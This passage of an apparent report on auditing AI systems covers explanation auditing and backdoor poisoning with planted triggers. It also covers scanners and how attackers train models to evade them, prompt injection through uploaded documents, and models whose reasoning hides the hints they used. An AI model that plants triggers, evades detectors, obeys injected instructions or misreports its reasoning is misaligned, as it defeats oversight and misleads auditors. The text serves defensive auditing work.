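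If each test finds a pair with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests find at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A 99 percent chance of finding one takes about 107 tests at the higher rate and about 1,700 at the lower one. Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers, 160 and 2,555. A public authority could run either number of tests, but a single borrower could not, and the service can block accounts that send many queries.

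These networks were also easier to audit than the worst case, in which the auditor would have to try every possible input, so failing to find a pair proves little. The definition also has a gap. A classifier that uses postcode as a stand-in for nationality counts as legitimate if postcode is on the permitted list.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

A consumer group could pool many borrowers' letters and check each explanation against the decisions the other borrowers received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters this would take.

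They treat an explanation of classifier $f$ at input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around $x$ together with a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match $f$ inside the region. "We reject applicants with incomes below 30,000 euros and debts above 10,000" has this form, with $g_x$ always answering "reject". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation gives the wrong decision:

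$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,\right].$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method and $\mu$ is the distribution of applicants. The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanation reaches it:

$$L_\gamma(E,f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,L(E,f,x) \geq \gamma\,\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, an explainability loss of 0.03 means that 3 percent of applicants received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers.

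The auditor has to estimate this number from $n$ randomly drawn applications with their decisions and explanations. An explanation can only fail the check if other applicants in the sample fall inside its region, so the size of the regions is decisive. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all applicants who fall inside the smallest region, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error the auditor will tolerate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that if

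$$n \leq \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{\,1-8\varepsilon}},$$

then for every auditing procedure there is a classifier and a set of explanations on which the estimate misses the tolerance at least one time in three. The proof requires $\varepsilon$ below 1/48, $\gamma$ below 1/3 and $\lambda$ below $\varepsilon^2$.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a smallest region that covers one applicant in a billion, the exponent is 0.92 and the bound is about 73,500 letters. An auditor with that many letters could still get the answer wrong a third of the time. On average, the sample would include only 0.00007 applicants from the smallest region. The main theorem also divides by $\varepsilon$ but leaves its constants unspecified, so 73,500 is the cautious figure.

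Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that is sure to work with enough data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs $1/\varepsilon^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ letters, which is about $10^{15}$ for the same case with $\gamma = 0.1$. The number an auditor needs lies within this very wide range, and both ends of the range are roughly inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

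Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example of how small an explanation's region can be. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. At any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that fits a linear rule inside a ball either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than one in a billion with 20 features. Real credit data may be less extreme, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that rule-type explanations for tables with few columns can be auditable. For images, they expect the regions to be tiny.

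The lower bound describes the worst case, and the framework does not cover explanations based on Shapley values, a common kind of attribution. Even a good score would not be enough to trust an explanation, which can match nearby decisions and still mislead in some other way. The assumption that limits the auditor most is that the sample is random. An auditor who could submit made-up applications could place as many as needed inside any region.

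### When honest explanations save work

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines whether explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to find out if a model's decisions depend on a particular feature. It assumes that the auditor chooses the queries and that the company answers truthfully.

Without explanations, the auditor can send pairs of applications that differ only in the feature in question. If one pair in a hundred produces different decisions, 299 random pairs give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such pair.

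For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual explanation replaces all of them. Such a classifier decides by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Its boundary between approval and rejection is flat, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is at a right angle to it. The change from an application $x$ to its nearest counterfactual $x'$ is therefore a multiple of the weights:

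$$x' - x = t\,w.$$

Suppose a bank scores applications by doubling the income, subtracting the debts and then subtracting 3, with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros. An applicant with 10,000 euros of each scores −2 and fails. The counterfactual, the nearest application at the boundary where the score is 0, has an income of 18,000 euros and debts of 6,000. In the bank's units, the changes are 0.8 and −0.4, which are 0.4 times the weights 2 and −1. If the bank also gave weight to a numerical rating of the postcode, the counterfactual would change that rating too, so an unchanged rating has a weight of zero.

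Anchor explanations, which give a region where the decision stays the same, can be true without helping the auditor. If a linear classifier's constant $b$ is zero, multiplying all of an applicant's features by the same positive number never changes the sign of the weighted sum, which determines the decision. A company could therefore always answer that the decision holds along the line from zero through the applicant. This is true of every such classifier, so the auditor cannot use it to rule any of them out. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries with anchors as without explanations.

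Typical anchors did better in Yadav and colleagues' experiments. With box-shaped anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear classifier on a dataset of adult incomes. Explanations also helped with decision trees, where the natural explanation is the path of questions leading to the decision. In a 188-node tree trained on the same dataset, an auditor who read these paths needed an average of 11 queries to discover that sex affected the tree's decisions, compared with 248 for random testing. In a 1,030-node tree for credit defaults, the numbers were 54 and 905.

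The single-query result depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear. In a neural network the decision boundary can curve, so a counterfactual that leaves postcode unchanged for one applicant doesn't show whether postcode affects the decision for the next. The result also depends on the company answering queries with the model it uses. If it answers every query with a different model, no set of queries will reveal the substitution.

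If the explanations are false but the decisions are genuine, the auditor can check an anchor by sending applications from inside its region. Yadav and colleagues use a standard inequality for random samples, by which 738 applications are enough to estimate how often the anchor holds to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, however small the region is. But the number of applications this check needs grows with the square of the desired precision, while the number needed to test pairs grows only in proportion to it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects lies should ignore the anchors and test the pairs. Counterfactuals are even harder to check, because showing that no closer one exists can take an impractical amount of computing.

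### What an attribution leaves open

An explanation can be given honestly and computed correctly and still not answer the auditor's question. A borrower who sees that income received a positive score will probably assume that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption can be wrong.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores $\Phi_j$ of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the reference inputs $\mu$:

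$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

An explanation method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, which adapts a game-theory rule for dividing a payout among players, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the input.

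An auditor wants to know which of two ways the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the score rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity the same for the second. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

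Tossing a coin achieves equality, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

Models can give a feature the same attribution and still respond differently when it changes slightly. Suppose three models score applicants on income alone, and the reference applicant earns 10,000 euros while the actual applicant earns 30,000. The first model gives everybody a score of 50. The second gives 50 at 10,000 euros, falls to 40 at 20,000, returns to 50 at 30,000 and keeps rising. The third gives 50 at 10,000 euros, rises to 60 at 20,000, returns to 50 at 30,000 and keeps falling. Under completeness, the attribution of income must be zero in all three, because the scores at 10,000 and 30,000 are equal. Yet a small raise would leave the actual applicant's score unchanged in the first model, increase it in the second and reduce it in the third.

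The theorem assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to include bends like these, as neural networks generally are, and that the reference lies outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. It does not apply to linear models, for which the common methods give the right answer. The plain gradient works for very small changes, because it is the slope at the applicant's own position.

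Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinary networks, because the awkward cases might not arise in real models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of increasing a feature's value and detect which features mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

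These mistakes also occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took attributions near zero as evidence that some entry requirements had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion does not follow from the attributions alone, according to their theorem.

An auditor who cannot trust the explanation can instead change the inputs and see how the output changes. For a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries can establish whether a 5 percent change in ten features moves the output by more than 1 percent. The test raises no false alarms and detects over 90 percent of real effects. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test would be impractical for all the pixels of an image.

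*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), another paper with an impossibility result, shows that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together.

An attribution can still suggest an experiment, as it did with the rulers and plasters in the skin-cancer classifier. The researchers could run that experiment because they had the model and could paste a plaster onto an image. A borrower who has only a letter from the lender cannot test the model this way.

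### Disagreement between explanations

A bank can also choose among several reputable explanation methods. These may rank the features of the same application differently, and Seth and Sankarapu (2025) observe in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

Retraining can change the ranking of features too. If income and tax paid carry almost the same information, one model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated like this, no full ranking can both match what each model relies on and stay the same across models. A borrower could therefore be given a different main reason for a decision after a routine update, even though the bank's decisions had barely changed.

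It would help to have an agreed measure of faithfulness. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Infidelity measures how well attribution scores predict the change in output when the input changes. The other two apply to explanations that select part of the input, $R$, as the reason. With $s$ as the model's score for its decision, they are

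$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R).$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, meaning the selected part supports the decision by itself, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning the decision weakens when that part is removed.

Suppose a model starts with a 40 percent probability of rejection. It adds 40 points if high debts appear in the application or in the credit bureau's file, and 10 points if the applicant has just changed jobs. An applicant with high debts in both places and a new job reaches 90 percent. The bank could give either of two reasons:

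| Reason given | Rejection probability with this reason alone | Rejection probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts in the application | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0 points |
| New job | 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points |

The debts are the more faithful reason when measured by sufficiency, but the new job is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness, because the bureau's file makes the debts in the application redundant.

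Shanklin and colleagues do not consider either measure mistaken. They think that requiring an explanation to be faithful does not determine which changes to the input should count or how to combine the results, and that these choices must be based on the explanation's purpose. They examine the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons by their average contribution in a method related to SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules and purposes of the notices justify some of the choices in this procedure but leave others unresolved.

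The audit criterion should specify the measure before anybody computes an explanation. Otherwise, a bank can pick the measure that makes its letters look best, and a second auditor using a different measure could fairly reach the opposite verdict.

### A language model's account of itself

The explanations that a language model writes for its own answers are the easiest for an auditor to read. To test them, researchers can give the model a prompt with an added detail that should not affect the answer, such as a hint that option B is correct. If the model then chooses B much more often, the hint has influenced it. The researchers then count how many of the changed answers come with reasoning that mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in such tests that models trained to reason at length often used a hint without mentioning it.

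The test measures how often a model fails to mention influences that the researchers planted. That rate may not apply to other influences, which may be easier or harder for the model to report. A model that mentions the hint may also still describe the rest of its reasoning inaccurately. In the experiment with the parameters named "max" and "min", renaming them revealed the cause of the error without relying on the model's own account.

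Training can also make a model's statements about itself systematically false, as *Pando* deliberately did with some of its models. An auditor who has only the text cannot tell these models from truthful ones by how plausible they sound. As with the bank's letter, the auditor has to change the input and see what happens to the answer, which requires query access to the model.

### Running the method, or proving that someone ran it

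The obvious remedy is to let auditors compute the explanations themselves, so that the company cannot edit them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access to the model could overcome the limits they found, but they do not specify what kind of access would be enough. An auditor who has the model's weights can choose the method and its settings, run several methods, and follow up each result with an experiment.

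The auditor still has to establish that the weights being analysed are the ones the company uses for its customers. If the company keeps the weights and runs the analysis on its own servers, as in the grey-box arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor also has to trust those servers. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to an attribution no matter who calculated it.

Cryptography offers a way to check the calculation while keeping the model secret. In Yadav and colleagues' ExpProof system, the bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify, without seeing the model, that the bank ran a specified version of LIME, a popular local surrogate method, on the model it had committed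 to.

LIME uses random variations of the application, so the bank could pick convenient ones. To prevent this, ExpProof generates them from two random numbers, one the bank has fixed in advance and one the customer sends with the application. LIME then finds the readable formula that best fits the model's answers. Repeating this search inside a proof would be slow, so the proof only verifies that the bank's formula is the best fit.

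Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks and random forests with three standard datasets. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. These times and this proof size are reasonable for a loan decision, but the models tested were far smaller than a modern language model.

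The proof rules out switching models between the decision and the explanation, or tampering with the calculation. It does not make LIME informative, and LIME did little better than guessing on Bilodeau and colleagues' image datasets. A bank can also commit to a discriminatory model and prove that it calculated every explanation correctly. The auditor needs other evidence to check how the bank trained the model and whether it follows the model's decisions.

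### Standards for interpretability claims

White-box explanations need checking even when nobody has a motive to deceive. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because the two studies had used different methods.

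Some of the trouble comes from small experimental choices. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, then copies the activation of one component $k$ from the normal run into the altered run. The score of the component is the resulting change in some measure $F$ of the output:

$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{altered run with } k \text{ restored}) - F(\text{altered run}).$$

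A large value suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour. But altering the prompt differently can change the result, and so can measuring probabilities instead of the raw scores the model calculates them from. Either choice may change which component ranks highest.

Lan and colleagues propose that researchers develop shared guidelines against such errors. A reviewer would check, for instance, whether a study tried several kinds of altered prompt, whether it reported failures as well as successes, and whether the method stopped finding patterns when applied to a randomised network. They also want an online platform where people can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a published study, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

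So far, this is a proposal for how to develop standards. Lan and colleagues warn that nobody should rely on such an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice, and that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour. They also cite work suggesting that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. If so, two teams could follow every guideline and still give an auditor different explanations of the same model.

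## Security of the model and of the system around it

A bank might give its loan officers an assistant, built on a language model, that reads applicants' documents and records a recommendation in the loan system. An applicant could upload a PDF with a hidden instruction to recommend approval. Someone could have slipped examples into the training data so that an odd phrase triggers the same recommendation. A thief could copy the model's weights from a badly protected server, and an employee with too many permissions could overwrite a recommendation by hand.

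All of this counts as security, which Berghoff and colleagues define as robustness against attacks on a system's integrity, confidentiality and availability. In a secure system, attackers cannot tamper with the system, read its secrets or stop it working. The hidden sentence and the odd phrase raise questions about every document that anyone could upload. The theft and the overwritten recommendation do not involve the model's computation.

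### Claims about every possible input

A criterion such as "no document can make the assistant break the bank's lending rules" has the form

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\ \text{the model's answer to } x \text{ is permitted},$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible inputs. A single forbidden answer refutes it. Permitted answers, however many, support it only for the inputs that produced them, and Berghoff and colleagues note that the input space of a typical AI system is far too large to test completely. A local explanation concerns one input, so ten thousand of them leave the same gap as ten thousand test results. Explaining a component inside the network covers many inputs at once, but only helps with components that the analyst has found and understood.

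The linear score from the earlier example, twice the income minus the debts minus 3, is simple enough for an explanation to settle such a claim. If applicants can misstate each amount by at most $\varepsilon$, in tens of thousands of euros, they can move the score by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(|2| + |-1|) = 3\varepsilon.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, or 1,000 euros, nobody can gain more than 0.3 points, so an applicant who is 2 points short cannot cheat their way to approval. In a neural network, the slope at one point does not guarantee such a limit, but an auditor can use it to choose a promising direction of attack when looking for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the criterion remains undecided unless somebody can prove mathematically that the network is robust over the whole range of inputs in question.

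The formula for finding incoherent pairs also applies to backdoors. If a trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of random inputs, the probability that $n$ independent inputs contain it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the trigger occurs in one of a million inputs, an auditor who explains 10,000 of them has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it, even if every explanation is faithful. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to explain about 3 million inputs.

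One in a million also overstates the auditor's chance of finding a trigger at random. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one model splits into four tokens (the words or word fragments a language model processes as units). That model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so four tokens drawn at random would match the trigger about once in $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ attempts.

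An auditor who tests 10,000 random inputs without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary inputs cause one. This is useful for estimating the risk of accidents but not of attacks, because an attacker knows the trigger phrase and types it on purpose.

The formula assumes that only the exact trigger works. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. Someone is therefore more likely to discover a trigger by accident than the formula suggests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

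Planting a backdoor takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

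The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models, so outside-the-box access alone would not be enough to find them. An auditor who had all the training data and read 10,000 random passages, each as long as a poisoned document, would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing one.

### Explaining a trigger and finding one

Explanation methods work well on a backdoor once the auditor has an input that sets it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continue an English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The components of a sparse autoencoder separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But the components that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language of the output. Switching off certain other components suppressed the foreign text, and activating some of them produced it without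 any trigger. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to tell these two kinds of component apart. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot compare prompts with and without it.

In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a model's suspicious behaviour to its trigger. They calculated how the model's activations would have to change to make a suspicious answer more likely, then looked for the sparse-autoencoder components that best matched that change. One of their models refused, always in the same words, to answer any message about fruit, and the two best-matching components concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher also worked out that a colleague had trained a model to respond to astrology combined with prophetic language.

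The methods then failed on more realistic models. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the researchers found no component for peanuts. They regard the earlier successes as weak evidence, because the backdoored models gave fixed replies related to the trigger, such as a refusal that mentions fruit. They also started their search from the forbidden behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know.

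### Scanning models for backdoors

Bullwinkel's group at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoored models that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Many backdoored models then reproduce training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and cuts them into candidate triggers.

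To rank the candidates, the scanner adds each one to the start of a few ordinary questions and examines the model's internal activity and output. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model makes little use of the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its choice of words becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests the ten highest-ranked candidates on further questions and reports a backdoor if at least one changes the answers enough.

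The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat one hateful sentence after a trigger. Detection rates ranged from 4 of 6 for a small Qwen model to 12 of 12 for Phi-4-mini. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

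When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them with a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the clean models. It would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. An auditor can check each flagged model because the scanner names a string, which the auditor can enter to see whether the result is harmful.

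The rates above also depend on who measured them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. On Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected 77 percent and ICLScan 42 percent, compared with 83 percent for the new scanner. The new scanner's detection rate may also be lower when other people test it on their own backdoors. Microsoft states that the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor and should not be treated as a complete solution.

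A trigger need not be a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), obsessive messages about Harry Potter trigger the backdoor. The paper tested whether the model's unprompted output would reveal the backdoor by having it write 512 texts. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it was not obsessive enough to trigger it. The test used a single setting for how the model chooses words, so it challenges the idea behind the Microsoft scanner but does not measure the scanner's performance.

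Other detectors examine only the weights and never run the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) covers adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a large model. The researchers summarise each adapter in 20 numbers and train a classifier on examples of clean and poisoned adapters. It classified every test adapter correctly in three families of models. But according to Khilar, the classifier needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and an attacker's adapter may not resemble those examples. Khilar also cites a study in which this kind of detection fell from perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters to little better than chance at 7 billion.

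Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples. It requires the original model and about five clean versions that somebody has fine-tuned, or trained a little further. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, it calculates a score $s_t$ for how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token. Raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean versions rank the tokens in much the same order. The method therefore compares each score with the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of that token's scores in the clean versions:

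$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest value was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It also flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from the comparison models' recipe. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six.

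Khilar then attacked the method more thoroughly than most papers on detection do. When the training that planted the backdoor also penalised a high score, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time. Restoring the weights that the method reads to their original values barely weakened the backdoors. The method had found a trace of the trigger, which a determined attacker can hide while keeping the trigger working. An auditor who publishes the exact scan in advance therefore lets an attacker train a model to evade it.

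Auditors with only black-box access can also search for triggers, though slowly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed the answers of six backdoored models back to them as input. A trigger turned up in 2.16 percent of these rounds, compared with 0.83 percent of rounds that repeated the same prompt. On clean models, feeding answers back raised false alarms in 2 of 1,185 rounds. If every round were independent and had these average rates, 100 rounds would have an 89 percent chance of finding a trigger in a backdoored model and a 16 percent chance of raising a false alarm on a clean one. However, the rates differed widely between models, and both false alarms came from the same model.

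Better scanners will not close the gap completely. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who trains certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights, if certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. Khilar points out that this attacker constructs the weights directly. An outsider who can only slip documents into the training data is weaker, and any trigger they plant may still be recoverable after training. The value of a clean scan therefore depends partly on who could have planted a backdoor, which the auditor has to find out by investigating the developer's servers, staff and suppliers.

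### Security outside the model

Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with a model's weights and tampering with the code that runs them. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file, so that merely loading the file runs the attacker's program. The weights in that file may be flawless, in which case explaining them would not reveal the attack. Malware scanners are the first defence.

Many other security criteria concern things entirely outside the weights. To check these, an auditor often relies on a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system with the owner's permission, or on a configuration review, in which the auditor reads the system's settings.

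| Criterion | What an explanation shows | Evidence that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot copy the weights | How the model computes, which is the same before and after a theft | Review of storage and network settings, access logs, penetration test |
| Only authorised people and programs can use or change the system | Nothing about accounts | List of accounts and their rights, attempts to exceed those rights |
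| Software libraries and model files are the approved versions | Nothing about libraries, and only the computation in a model file | Inventory of components, hashes and signed files, malware scan |
| The assistant can take only permitted actions | Why the model requested an action in one examined case | Permission settings, test with a forbidden request |
| Untrusted content cannot give the assistant orders | Whether a planted sentence influenced one examined answer | Review of the code that separates content from actions, penetration test with planted orders |
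| The model that customers use is the one the auditor examined | How the examined model computes | Comparison of hashes, attested run |

A criterion about the theft of model weights has to specify which attackers the protection should stop. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, graded the protection of weights by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Protection that stops a curious employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so "the weights are secure" is too vague for an auditor to check. The auditor also has to consider theft through ordinary queries, because people can sometimes reconstruct part of a model from its answers. A review of the server's settings would miss this risk if it did not include limits on queries.

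Penetration tests have the same weakness as searches for a trigger. If a team fails to break in within two weeks, a better team or a third week might have succeeded. Configuration reviews sometimes give a firmer answer because they cover a finite list. For example, an auditor can compare every account that may read the weights with the list of current staff and find any that belong to people who have left. This works only if the list of accounts is complete, so auditors combine configuration reviews with penetration tests.

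Restricting a model's tool permissions can remove the need to prove how the model behaves on every input. The bank wants to be sure that no document can trick its assistant into approving a loan, and explaining the language model cannot establish this. But the bank can allow the assistant's account to read applications and write summaries, and block it from recording decisions. If the loan system enforces this setting, no trigger or hidden sentence can make the assistant approve a loan. The auditor can read the permission in a few minutes and test it by sending an approval from the assistant's account. The assistant could still write a misleading summary that persuades a loan officer, so the setting limits the damage but does not make the model secure.

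A language model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Feature attribution might help an investigation by showing that such a sentence pushed the model towards approval in one case, but it cannot show that the model will ignore every other wording. To avoid relying on the model for this, the bank can write ordinary program code that blocks risky actions, or sends them to a person for approval, once the assistant has read an outside document. The auditor can read this code and test it by planting instructions in test documents.

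Some AI assistants load skills, packages of third-party instructions and code that teach them new tasks. Companies use automatic scanners to decide which skills to admit. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compares scanners on pairs of skills, one harmless and one altered to do damage. A scanner from Cisco admitted none of the altered skills that send out private data, but it admitted half of those that make destructive changes and all of those that switch off safeguards. Another scanner, SkillSpector, admitted only one of the skills that switch off safeguards, but it blocked between 47.2 and 87.5 percent of the harmless skills in each of four categories. A statement that "all skills passed a security scan" is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which scanner the company used and what it misses.

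A system can also fail when each of its components works properly. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a mental health chatbot for employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis. A language model then replies as if to a crisis, and the company files a formal report, although the employee was only briefly stressed. An explanation of the language model would show that it responded sensibly to its input. The fault lies in how the components interact, and a different organisation may run each component and see little of the others.

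The auditor of the loan assistant may therefore need records from the bank and from the separate companies that built the model, host it and supply its filters. Contracts have to give the auditor access to all these records. Neumann and Singh point out that open weights do not remove the problem, because the software around an open model can remain closed.

A general AI checklist does not guarantee that an auditor will ask about these things either. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three official frameworks line by line, including the AI risk management framework of the American standards institute NIST. It records 136 security concerns, such as vague requirements and unenforceable controls, and judges that the NIST framework leaves unaddressed 69 percent of the risks identified in it. That percentage depends on the researchers' own ratings of likelihood and severity.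 The paper acknowledges that the British and European frameworks were designed mainly to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI. It warns organisations that use such frameworks as security standards against assuming that a compliant system is safe from attack.

### Hashes and signatures

As with explanations, the auditor has to make sure that the company serves its customers the audited model. The company may serve a different one by mistake, to save money, or because it trained a well-behaved model specially for the audit.

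The auditor could send the same questions to the public service and to the audited weights and compare the answers. A clear mismatch would reveal a substitution, but small differences could arise by chance because language models choose words partly at random. Matching answers would not rule out a substitution, because the company could recognise the auditor's account and direct its questions to the audited model while giving everyone else a different one.

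A hash allows a more exact comparison. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same value. The auditor calculates $H(M)$ for the audited model $M$ and puts it in the audit report. Anyone with access to the file on the company's server can later calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the report.

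A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it is not evidence of their quality. Hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. Companies often quantise a model before serving it, rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The quantised model behaves much like the original but has a different hash, so the auditor needs to either audit the quantised version or obtain evidence of how it was produced from the original.

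A signature adds the identity of whoever vouches for the file. The signer uses a secret private key to calculate a signature $\sigma$ from the file's hash, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that $\sigma$ belongs to that hash and was made with the private key. If a software supplier signs each release, the bank can refuse to install a library that someone altered in transit. But a signature does not show that the file is safe. A supplier who has unknowingly trained a model with a backdoor will sign it as readily as a clean one, and a thief who steals the private key can sign any file in the supplier's name.

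### Attesting the run

Hashes and signatures identify a file, but the customer still has to trust the company that its server loaded that file. Hardware attestation is meant to let the customer verify this. It relies on a secure enclave, a shielded part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that not even the computer's owner can read or tamper with it.

When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. A secure chip signs these hashes with a private key that cannot leave the chip. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can then check that a genuine enclave is running a known program.

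In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to run an audit without showing the developer the test questions or the auditor the weights.

1. An enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurements of the software and the new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the test data.
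3. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the hashes, runs the test in a sealed-off area and produces a single result $R$.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the data to $R$. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
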